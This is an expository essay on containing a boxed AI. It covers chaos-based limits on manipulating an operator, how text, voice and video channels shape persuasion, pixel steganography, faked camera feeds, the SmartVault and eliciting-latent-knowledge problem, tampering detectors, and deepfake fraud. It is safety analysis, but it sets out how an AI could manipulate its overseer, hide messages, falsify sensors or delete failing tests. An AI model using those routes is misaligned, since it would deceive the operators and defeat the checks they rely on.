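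### Finite machines and machines that change

Turing's result is about machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a finite amount. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so a large enough computer could work out whether it stops. Melo and colleagues note that this checker would have to be far bigger than the computer it checks, and that checking the checker would require a bigger one still.

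In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to the proposal to rely on finite machines that always stop. He grants that one fixed finite system can be checked, although this can take an impractical amount of computation. But no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems, and none can determine, for every AI that rewrites itself, whether a property certified today will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that a certificate is guaranteed to last only if the AI has stopped changing.

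This too is a limit on general methods. The company with the locked room can forbid its oracle to alter its own code, or demand a fresh proof before each change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses boxing and similar measures as sacrifices developers have to make, each of which reduces generality, speed or exactness. An oracle that never changes could still be very useful for designing batteries. But the operator changes as she learns from every session, so the result of a test she passed before meeting the AI might no longer hold a year later.

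### How far ahead anyone can predict

The chaos argument comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider an AI with unlimited intelligence that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that there are some things it could not predict, possibly including what a human brain will do.

Chaotic systems show sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means two copies that start in almost the same state diverge exponentially until they have little in common. Weather is the usual example, and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days.

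A short calculation gives the limit. Let d be the error in your measurement of the starting state, and let T be the time in which errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. (T is the system's Lyapunov time.) After a time t the error is d × e^(t/T). If D is the largest error you can tolerate, your forecast remains useful until d × e^(t/T) = D, which gives a prediction horizon of

t = T ln(D/d)

The initial error appears inside a logarithm, so better measurement helps very little. Measuring a million times more precisely adds T × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 T, to the horizon. Another million-fold improvement adds only another 14 T. More intelligence can't get around this, because the forecaster lacks information about the starting state.

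In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and separated by gaps of 5 cm. Two balls that arrive side by side, a tiny distance apart, hit the curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown at least fivefold. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, so you can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

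In this game T is about 0.62 bounces. Someone who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds about nine bounces. Quantum mechanics then prevents any further gain, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. An AI might try to simulate the operator, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send her the one that worked. If her brain is chaotic in the relevant respects, the simulation would soon stop matching her. An image or a string of text designed to produce one exact response would have the same problem. AI Impacts also dismisses stories in which an AI's remark changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation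 and so starts a long chain of events ending in catastrophe. Heninger and Johnson suspect the limit on persuasion is fairly low. They suggested comparing this guess with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players do much better than the twelve-bounce limit suggests. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to the flippers, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table. He still concludes that you can't plan a consistently good strategy if you can't predict what will happen.

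Commenters on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* dispute this conclusion. One objects that the calculation describes a ball with nobody playing, so it has no bearing on how skilful a player can be. Another quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. The first commenter adds that fast control can make up for poor prediction. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds if left alone, but quick and fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

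The horizon formula explains why feedback is effective. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction. The player would need no more precision for twelve thousand bounces than for twelve. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, since it would also imply that humans can't make plans.

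An AI in conversation gets this kind of feedback whenever the operator answers, and voice or video could give it more. It would not need to predict what she will think days in advance, because it could say something, see how she reacts, and adjust.

Feedback is useless, however, without a dependable way to make corrections. The pinball player has flippers, which do much the same thing each time. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), the controller of a chaotic brain must be able to send in signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, faster than the errors grow. If the brain amplifies the random motion of its own molecules, the controller would have to make roughly atom-sized corrections inside the brain, which nobody can do through a screen and a speaker.

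If chaos instead dies out at some intermediate scale, perhaps because the noise from many molecules averages out before it affects the firing of neurons, the disturbances that matter would come from outside the person. An AI that controls what she sees and hears might control many of them.

Some ways of influencing people clearly work dependably. Most people answer a direct question, leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, and go back to an adviser whose last suggestion worked. Using these methods requires no knowledge of the person's neurons. Vinge's prisoner similarly relied on his masters to act on advice that looked helpful. It is unknown whether any such method would dependably make a trained operator break a rule that she understands and agrees with.

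### Whether the operator's brain is chaotic where it matters

AI Impacts reviews the evidence at each scale, relying heavily on a 2003 review article by Korn and Faure. The evidence for chaos is good in small parts of nervous systems. Single neurons from sea slugs and lobsters can behave chaotically. In a group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, measuring a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by about 20 doublings, or at most a fifth of a second.

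Experiments on the senses are more ambiguous. When researchers flashed a light at the retina of a salamander or a person, the response was regular at low rates and became chaotic above 15 flashes a second. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. The rabbit result partly supports the other side, because it suggests that a familiar stimulus can produce the kind of repeatable response a manipulator would want.

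The evidence for chaos is weakest for the whole brain. Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some researchers find signs of chaos in recordings from healthy people, while others show that certain kinds of random noise look much the same. The evidence is clear for epileptic seizures, when uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring that state a million times more precisely would then add 6 to 10 seconds to a forecast. These figures may not apply to a person considering an AI's request, since people don't do that during a seizure.

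None of these experiments measured a decision. Chaos in the parts of a system doesn't always make the whole unpredictable. The path of each air molecule in the locked room becomes unpredictable almost at once, yet the room's temperature is easy to forecast. Similarly, the operator's neurons may fire unpredictably while she reliably arrives at nine, reads the reply and emails the recipe. AI Impacts agrees that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance, and says that it is hard to establish an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms up to behaviour. It concludes that completely predicting or controlling a brain is impossible. That may well be true, but an AI would need far less than complete control to get one door opened.

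An AI could also work with probabilities. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding them. A casino, for example, can predict its profits without predicting each spin of the roulette wheel. An AI that knew only which kinds of appeal tend to work on people like the operator could choose among them without simulating her.

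Chaos does limit the AI's plans when they depend on a long sequence of exact human reactions with no chance to correct course. Designers could make more plans depend on such sequences by giving the AI less feedback, for example by allowing it only one message. But chaos also limits the designers' own predictions. To set a bound on the channel, they have to justify the claim that the operator will not do certain things whatever she reads or hears. If her decisions depended on amplified molecular noise, neither the AI nor the designers could be sure whether she would open the door.

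## What audio and video add to text

A company that boxes an AI has to decide how the AI may communicate with its human operator. It could allow only typed replies, let the AI speak, or give it a video screen and a camera pointed at the operator. Moving from text to video changes how much information reaches the operator and how much of it she consciously notices. It can also give the AI a face and a voice, and let it watch how she reacts.

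### How much each channel can carry

Information theory measures a message by how many other messages the sender could have sent instead. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. English carries little information per letter because much of it is predictable. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people process information, puts English at about one bit per character. A 500-word reply has about 3,000 characters, counting spaces, so it carries about 3,000 bits.

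A standard digital telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second at 8 bits per sample, or 64,000 bits per second. One high-definition video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, or about 50 million bits. If the AI reads a 500-word reply aloud at 160 words a minute, a comfortable rate for listeners, the reply takes about 188 seconds.

| How the 500-word reply arrives | Calculation | Bits |
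| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed text | 3,000 characters × 1 bit | 3,000 |
| Telephone speech | 188 seconds × 64,000 bits | 12 million |
| Streamed video | 188 seconds × 8 million bits | 1.5 billion |
| Uncompressed video, 30 frames a second | 188 seconds × 30 × 50 million bits | 280 billion |

The streaming rate is for a high-quality YouTube video and comes from Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. It is far below the uncompressed rate because each frame resembles the one before and compression drops detail that viewers rarely notice.

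The figure for text is an average for ordinary English, but an AI doesn't have to write ordinary English. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so 3,000 freely chosen characters could carry nearly 20,000 bits. Anyone setting a limit should use the larger number, unless something checks that the reply is normal prose.

A channel's capacity measures how many different messages it can carry, not how much a message affects the person who receives it. Random static uses every bit of an uncompressed picture and persuades nobody. A doctor who tells a patient whether a lump is benign may change the patient's life while conveying at most one bit.

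Extra capacity helps an AI only if it is short of options, and text already provides a great many. With 3,000 bits it can choose among 2³⁰⁰⁰ messages, or about 10⁹⁰³. Suppose only one message in a trillion would get the operator to open the door, and that such messages are scattered at random. Forty bits of choice, about 40 characters of English, would then probably include one. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it may be zero. But if no text would work and some video would, the likely reason is that video can do things text can't do at all, such as imitate a colleague's voice. (Capacity matters more when it is tiny, because designers can then count the possible answers.)

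### How much of it a person notices

A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People use information far more slowly when they perform a task. A fast typist copying a manuscript processes about 10 bits per second, and a memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds processed about 18. Most of the tasks Zheng and Meister review have rates within a few-fold of 10 bits per second, so the senses take in roughly 100 million times more information than behaviour uses.

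By one estimate, people take in about 13 bits per second when listening to English and 28 to 45 when reading it, so they get words two or three times faster from text than from speech. An operator reading a typed reply takes in most of the information the channel carries, while an operator watching streamed video can use about one bit in 800,000.

Much of the rest is lost early. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, and sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point where she is looking. Zheng and Meister also doubt that people absorb much information unconsciously. They discuss kittens whose visual cortex was rewired by growing up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges with orientations in a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

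The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks, but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The method also ignores whatever doesn't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses but not how hard, because pressing slightly harder doesn't change the text.

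That exclusion matters a lot for a boxed AI because the operator's mood or her trust in the AI could shift without showing up in any measurement of this kind. A low rate doesn't make her safe either. The kittens learned only two bits, but that was enough to reorganise part of their brains. The decision to open the door is a single bit, and at 10 bits per second she could take in 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day.

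A person watching a video notices much less than what reaches her, so she could not report most of what it had shown her. That makes her a poor witness if something goes wrong. It doesn't show that the part she failed to notice can influence her.

### Faces and voices

A typed reply has no age, accent or facial expression, which people use to judge a speaker even when these have no bearing on the argument. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?*, a study of how viewers assess news, cites the debate between Kennedy and Nixon. Radio listeners were sure that Nixon had won, while television viewers thought Kennedy had. Later research found that viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits than listeners did.

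Unlike Kennedy and Nixon, an AI could choose a face and voice to suit the listener, and change them without changing its words. Researchers already vary AI voices in experiments. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. Every agent followed the same prompt but spoke in a randomly chosen male or female voice.

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) is the best direct comparison of video with text, and it used ordinary clips made by people. The researchers ran two survey experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing. The researchers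 then asked them whether the event in the clip had really happened (for example, whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public college should be free) and whether they agreed with the message.

Compared with text, video made people more likely to believe that the event had happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid clips. Its advantage in changing attitudes was only 0.08 and 0.11. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. Across all 72 clips, the largest effect on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

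Calling this result "minimal" understates it in one respect, because video roughly doubled the effect of text. But the effect of text was itself very small. Reading the transcript shifted attitudes by only 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing. If an AI's text alone could strongly persuade its operator, it would matter whether video adds a fixed amount to that effect or multiplies it, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

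A transcript is a dull way to present an argument, and Wittenberg and colleagues think well-written prose would probably narrow the gap between text and video. Their co-author David Rand said in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video might get more attention in a crowded news feed, but this hardly applies to an operator whose job is to look at the screen.

Health research is mixed on whether video influences people more than text. In *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a trial of obesity prevention among Dutch adults, both versions lowered energy intake, but only the video version lowered body mass index. However, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text, perhaps because readers have to imagine more for themselves.

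### Trials with AI that talks

Few experiments have compared an AI that types with one that speaks or has a face, and their results conflict. In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI simulation of their future selves by text, by voice or through an avatar. Measures of engagement, trust and persuasion did not differ significantly between the formats. But the statistics imply only about 92 participants in four groups, or about 23 in each. An experiment of that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which is several times the gap that Wittenberg and colleagues found.

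A larger trial found a clear advantage for avatars. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with one of four avatars, a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. All five AIs had the same facts about packaging and waste. Participants chose between pairs of products on a screen before and after.

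People who spoke with any of the avatars shifted towards sustainable products more than people who typed to the chatbot. The avatars' advantage over the chatbot (regression coefficients of 0.40 to 0.60) was almost identical to their advantage over no conversation, so the typed conversation seems to have had almost no effect on this task. That is odd, because typed conversations with AI have changed people's views in many other trials. No one bought anything, and only the whale improved broader environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. Participants who talked to an avatar saw a face, heard a voice and spoke instead of typing, and the trial can't show which of these differences mattered.

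Voice on its own has had even less testing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI persuaded people in both text and audio, but the audio group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they listened. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions. They had no text group, and they call the evidence comparing voice with text sparse. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that would allow a cleaner test of the effect of faces, because it changes the avatar without changing a commercial AI's words or voice.

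Other features of a conversation can easily affect persuasion more than the medium does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition fees that states charge their residents. Typed conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. This doesn't show that text is the stronger medium, because the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could answer objections. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, at least three times the effect Wittenberg and colleagues found from switching from transcript to video.

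The measured difference in persuasiveness between video and text is too small and inconsistent to justify treating video as much more dangerous. It also gives no reason to think video is safer, since a video screen can display text and so lets an AI do everything a text-only AI can. The better reasons for caution about video are that people believe what they see on it, that it may come with a camera, and that nobody can inspect it properly.

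### An AI that can watch the operator

In a closed loop, the AI observes a person's reactions and adjusts what it presents next. A typed conversation is already a closed loop, and this seems to make the AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), typed conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, they were 52 percent more persuasive. Some of the gain may come from the extra words and time in a conversation.

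However, typing gives an AI very little information about a person. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, the typical participant typed only 68 words in the whole conversation, or about 400 bits, and chose what to send. A microphone would also pick up a sigh or a hesitation, and a camera would show the operator frowning, rereading a line or glancing at the door. These signals might reveal her doubts about a proposal before she had decided whether to mention them.

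The AI would also get feedback much more often than it does by text. The typed conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* averaged seven turns in nine minutes, so the AI could change course about once every 77 seconds. A voice model like GPT-Live could change course many times a second, and frequent small corrections can make up for predicting poorly, as they do in pinball.

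The feedback loop can run over months as well as seconds. An AI that speaks to the same operator every day could use a warm voice in some sessions and a brisk one in others, then keep the one that makes her stay longer.

It is hard to say how much an AI would gain from seeing or hearing people. A frown might mean doubt or a headache, and none of these trials compares an AI that can see the person with one that can't. Designers can decide what the AI may see and hear separately from what it may show. The company could let its AI display diagrams of a battery without giving it a camera or microphone, and would lose almost nothing that it wants. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) go further, suggesting that above some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not have two-way conversations, and that above a still higher level people should be very careful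 even with its log files.

### Why video is harder to inspect

The company can hold a typed reply for a day while a second person reads it slowly. It can also have someone paraphrase the reply, so that the operator sees its content but not the AI's wording. Paraphrasing destroys most hidden codes and any effect that depends on exact wording, but a good paraphrase would preserve a persuasive argument.

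Paraphrasing a video in this way turns it into text. A 500-word description of the three-minute reply keeps about one part in 500,000 of the streamed version. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, transcripts that described the videos in this way had roughly half as much effect on attitudes as the videos did. A filter that turned video into text would therefore remove some of the AI's influence, but it would also defeat the purpose of allowing video.

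Checking the original audio or video is slow. At 30 frames a second, three minutes of video contains 5,400 frames, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need an hour and a half. She would still miss anything that exists only in motion, such as a flicker or a change of expression. Like an operator, she would also be exposed to whatever she was checking for. A live conversation leaves no time for such a review, since even a delay of a few seconds would spoil the exchange.

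Some of the content may not be meant for people. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI asked for images might hide messages in them, or code that exploits flaws in image-processing software. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and changing one of them by 1 makes no visible difference. If an AI used only the last bit of each value, a single high-definition frame could hide 6.2 million bits, as much information as two thousand 500-word replies. The operator would see an ordinary picture, but another program or AI that received the file might read the message. Compressing the image again would destroy a message hidden this way, though not necessarily one with a sturdier encoding. Text can also carry hidden messages, but it has far less room for them.

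One compromise is to let the AI produce only text and have a separate, trusted program read it aloud in a fixed voice. The operator can then listen while she works, and the AI controls only the words. The trial by Frantzi and colleagues and the audio test in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* both used a separate speech program in much the same way, so we can learn little from them about an AI that shapes the sound of its own voice.

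The same method could animate a fixed face. The AI would then have no control over tone or expression, and an inspector would have only text to check. But text alone can still be persuasive. In the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI communicated only by text and was more persuasive than human experts.

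## False pictures of the world

An AI can also lead an operator to do harm even when she reasons well. Suppose a monitor in the locked room shows the corridor outside, and one afternoon she sees smoke and a colleague lying on the floor. She opens the door and runs to help. This is the right decision if the footage is genuine, but if the AI generated it, she has opened the box for the same good reasons.

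The fake footage is a falsified feed. She can protect herself from persuasion to some extent by thinking harder about the arguments, but this helps much less against a falsified feed, because her evidence is false and she needs other evidence. A direct stimulus effect, such as a perceptual illusion or a seizure, doesn't depend on whether she believes the picture is a record of anything.

If an AI types "there is a fire in the corridor", the person reading has to decide whether to trust it. If the AI controls the monitor, it can show her a fire without needing her trust, because she thinks she is seeing the corridor for herself. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the clearest advantage of video over text was that it made people more inclined to believe an event had happened.

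A company that sensibly keeps its corridor camera off the AI's computer might still ask the AI to clean up noisy microscope images or summarise a month of test data. The operator would then see those results only as the AI presented them. The AI's advice could also make a measurement misleading without the data passing through its computer. For example, it might suggest an electrolyte that does well on the laboratory's standard test but fails in use.

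### The diamond in the SmartVault

The best-known analysis of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery that can stop even very skilled thieves. People can't work out how to operate all the machinery, so an AI uses it to guard the diamond, and a person judges the results through a camera.

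The AI works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. A second model, trained on people's judgements of such footage, estimates how good the predicted footage would look to a person.
3. A search procedure compares many action sequences and chooses the one with the best estimate.

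Some of these sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The person sees the same footage either way and gives it the same rating. If the best honest plan keeps a diamond on camera 95 percent of the time and the best tampering plan does so 99 percent of the time, the search will choose tampering. The Alignment Research Center's later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns of this outcome whenever corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the real goal, and faking a picture of a diamond may well be easier than defeating an expert thief.

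The AI selects actions that lead to footage people like. Deception is one way to get such footage, so the AI could deceive people without having a separate goal of doing so. More attentive judges would catch clumsy tampering, but the AI's search would then favour whatever tampering they still missed.

### Two reporters that agree until it matters

ARC saw a possible solution in the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the diamond. Its calculations must have accounted for the tampering somewhere, and in that sense the predictor contains information about it. ARC calls the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

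The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The trainers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will still answer accurately when the scenes are too complicated for people to judge.

At least two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the vault, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports its location. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. The two give the same answers in simple scenes, but after successful tampering the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human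 simulator reports that it is safe.

The Alignment Research Center later sharpened the contrast with two worlds that produce identical footage, only one of which still has its diamond. Its *ELK prize results* explains that the human simulator must give the same answers in both. If the trainers ever mislabel a scene, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistake.

Harder training questions don't clearly solve the problem. In one scheme that Christiano and colleagues considered, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the footage herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, rules them out, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates someone who checks all hundred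 flaws gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into two theorems. It calls an AI an evaluation simulator if it answers as its evaluator would, whether the evaluator is a person or a machine. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. So no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty.

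The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favour any AI over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some solutions, apparently including simpler ones, and they might favour the honest reporter, but nobody knows whether they do. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to influence which behaviour a model learns. The researchers told the model during training how easily its evaluator could be swayed, and then, in use, told it that the evaluator was strict. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and training partly rewarded agreement even when the user was wrong. The model agreed with wrong answers 47.9 percent of the time after ordinary training and 21.6 percent with the new method. The second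 figure is an average over nine runs, and the method failed in three of them. Anyone can identify the failed runs when the task is arithmetic, but nobody could do so for the tasks given to an AI in the vault.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering from a model's internal activity. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of a good result.

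One set turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A list represents the vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run code that may change it. Three checks then measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and test whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the other two checks so they always pass.

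The most promising method in *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* uses failed attempts at tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, their footage will be blatantly inconsistent. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from cases they knew to be clean. They hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that had fooled every check.

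They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond programs, the two best probes scored 0.93 and 0.91. On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead, the same method beat simpler ones but was still far from perfect. On a fourth task, judging whether a program that passes all its tests is correct, no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers had written the diamond tampering themselves, and the models were tiny by today's standards.

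The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a related approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A detector would learn how the predictor normally arrives at the prediction that the camera will show a diamond, and raise an alarm when the predictor arrives at it in another way. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this idea on "quirky" models trained to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it came with the name Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's questions. Its average score was 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*.

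Some of that success came from recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the test with 16 names of each type and found it harder. The best average was 0.94 for one model and 0.79 for another, and the detectors did little better than guessing on many of the second model's tasks outside arithmetic. The best detectors had also seen unlabelled examples from the test itself. Such access is reasonable for a developer who can learn from each failure, but the owner of a vault needs to catch the first attempt.

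*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score, 0.997, for a detector that reads a coding model's internal activity as the model writes, to spot shortcuts such as deleting a test that the code would fail. Using the detector to penalise cheating during training cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The model cheated mainly because its instructions invited it to. With neutral instructions in one setting, it took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of attempts.

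The result is encouraging for tampering that people or other models can recognise afterwards. Jiang and colleagues could label each of nearly 137,000 attempts because another AI could identify what the model had done from the finished files. The SmartVault's owners have no such labels for the tampering that worries them most. A detector trained on clumsy tampering might also catch expert tampering, but only the earlier, less successful experiments tested anything like that.

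Lie detectors are also hard to test fairly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it often couldn't verify that models trained to lie for research believed the opposite of what they said. Researchers therefore can't be sure what a lie detector's score on such models means, whether good or bad.

### How often people spot a fake

An operator might not recognise a fabricated picture. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) surveys earlier research, including a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, and reports that people's accuracy at detecting fakes can stay close to chance across different media. Faces are particularly hard. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies with accuracy figures for photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guessing on the best fakes.

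People do better with video, where a fake has to keep movement and sound consistent. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 79 percent of real videos and 72 percent of fake ones correctly. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker was really the person named, and they identified 73 percent of the fakes correctly. The raters in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) outperformed the automatic detectors they were compared with. The raters were almost always right when they called a video fake, but they missed 29 percent of the fakes.

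In all three studies, which used different videos, people missed more than a quarter of the fakes. People also don't seem to know when they are wrong. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were equally confident about real and fake videos. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people clips with sound from two public collections. On one collection, accuracy rose from 63 to 68 percent when participants judged again after receiving corrections, but their confidence stayed about 12 percentage points above their accuracy. Both collections are at least five years old, so current fakes may be harder to spot.

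An operator would also have a harder task than the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, who were looking for fakes and made half of their judgements about them. Suppose that only one clip in a thousand on the operator's monitor is fake. At the error rates in that study, she would raise about 290 false alarms for every fake she caught, and she would probably stop raising alarms long before she reached that number. It would help that she knows her colleagues and can consider whether a scene makes sense, but someone making a fake specifically for her can allow for that.

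### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, fraudsters used fake video to steal HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, from the British design firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after the call. The first news report, Kong's *'Everyone looked real'*, described digital recreations of the finance chief and several other people. The employee then made 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office.

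The fake was less sophisticated than this suggests. In Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, the security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public video and voice recordings. The answer doesn't name the firm. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee, and the fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message. Police had recorded only three cases involving deepfakes by the end of May that year, so the fraud is good evidence that the method can work but weak evidence of how often it does.

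The employee had in effect checked a suspicious email by a second route, the video meeting. The check was worthless because the fraudsters had chosen and supplied that route too. Head office could expose the fraud because it knew independently what the finance chief had asked for.

Police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions, and to verify any request for money by phone. The first two checks would probably have exposed a recording, but they are poor protection against an AI that generates video during a conversation, as Google's commercial avatars already do. Verifying by phone still helps if the person already has the right number.

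### Evidence that does not pass through the AI

A boxed AI has fewer ways to falsify what sensors show than the AI in the SmartVault, which operates machinery near the sensors. If the corridor camera has its own cable to its own monitor, and the sandbox holds, the AI can't change the picture, however intelligent it is, unless someone outside the machine does something for it, such as updating the monitor's software on its advice.

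Extra sensors help only to the extent that they fail independently. If an attacker has an independent one in ten chance of fooling each of three cameras, the chance of fooling all three is one in a thousand. But if one computer stores all the footage, breaking into that computer defeats all three at once. Sensors also cover only a small part of the world. A reader of the LessWrong version of Roger and colleagues' *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we want AI to do. Roger and colleagues accept a narrower version of this objection, since their approach covers only concrete outcomes that appear soon after the AI acts. For example, sensors can show whether a power plant is producing electricity, but not whether a research programme will produce useful results in ten years.

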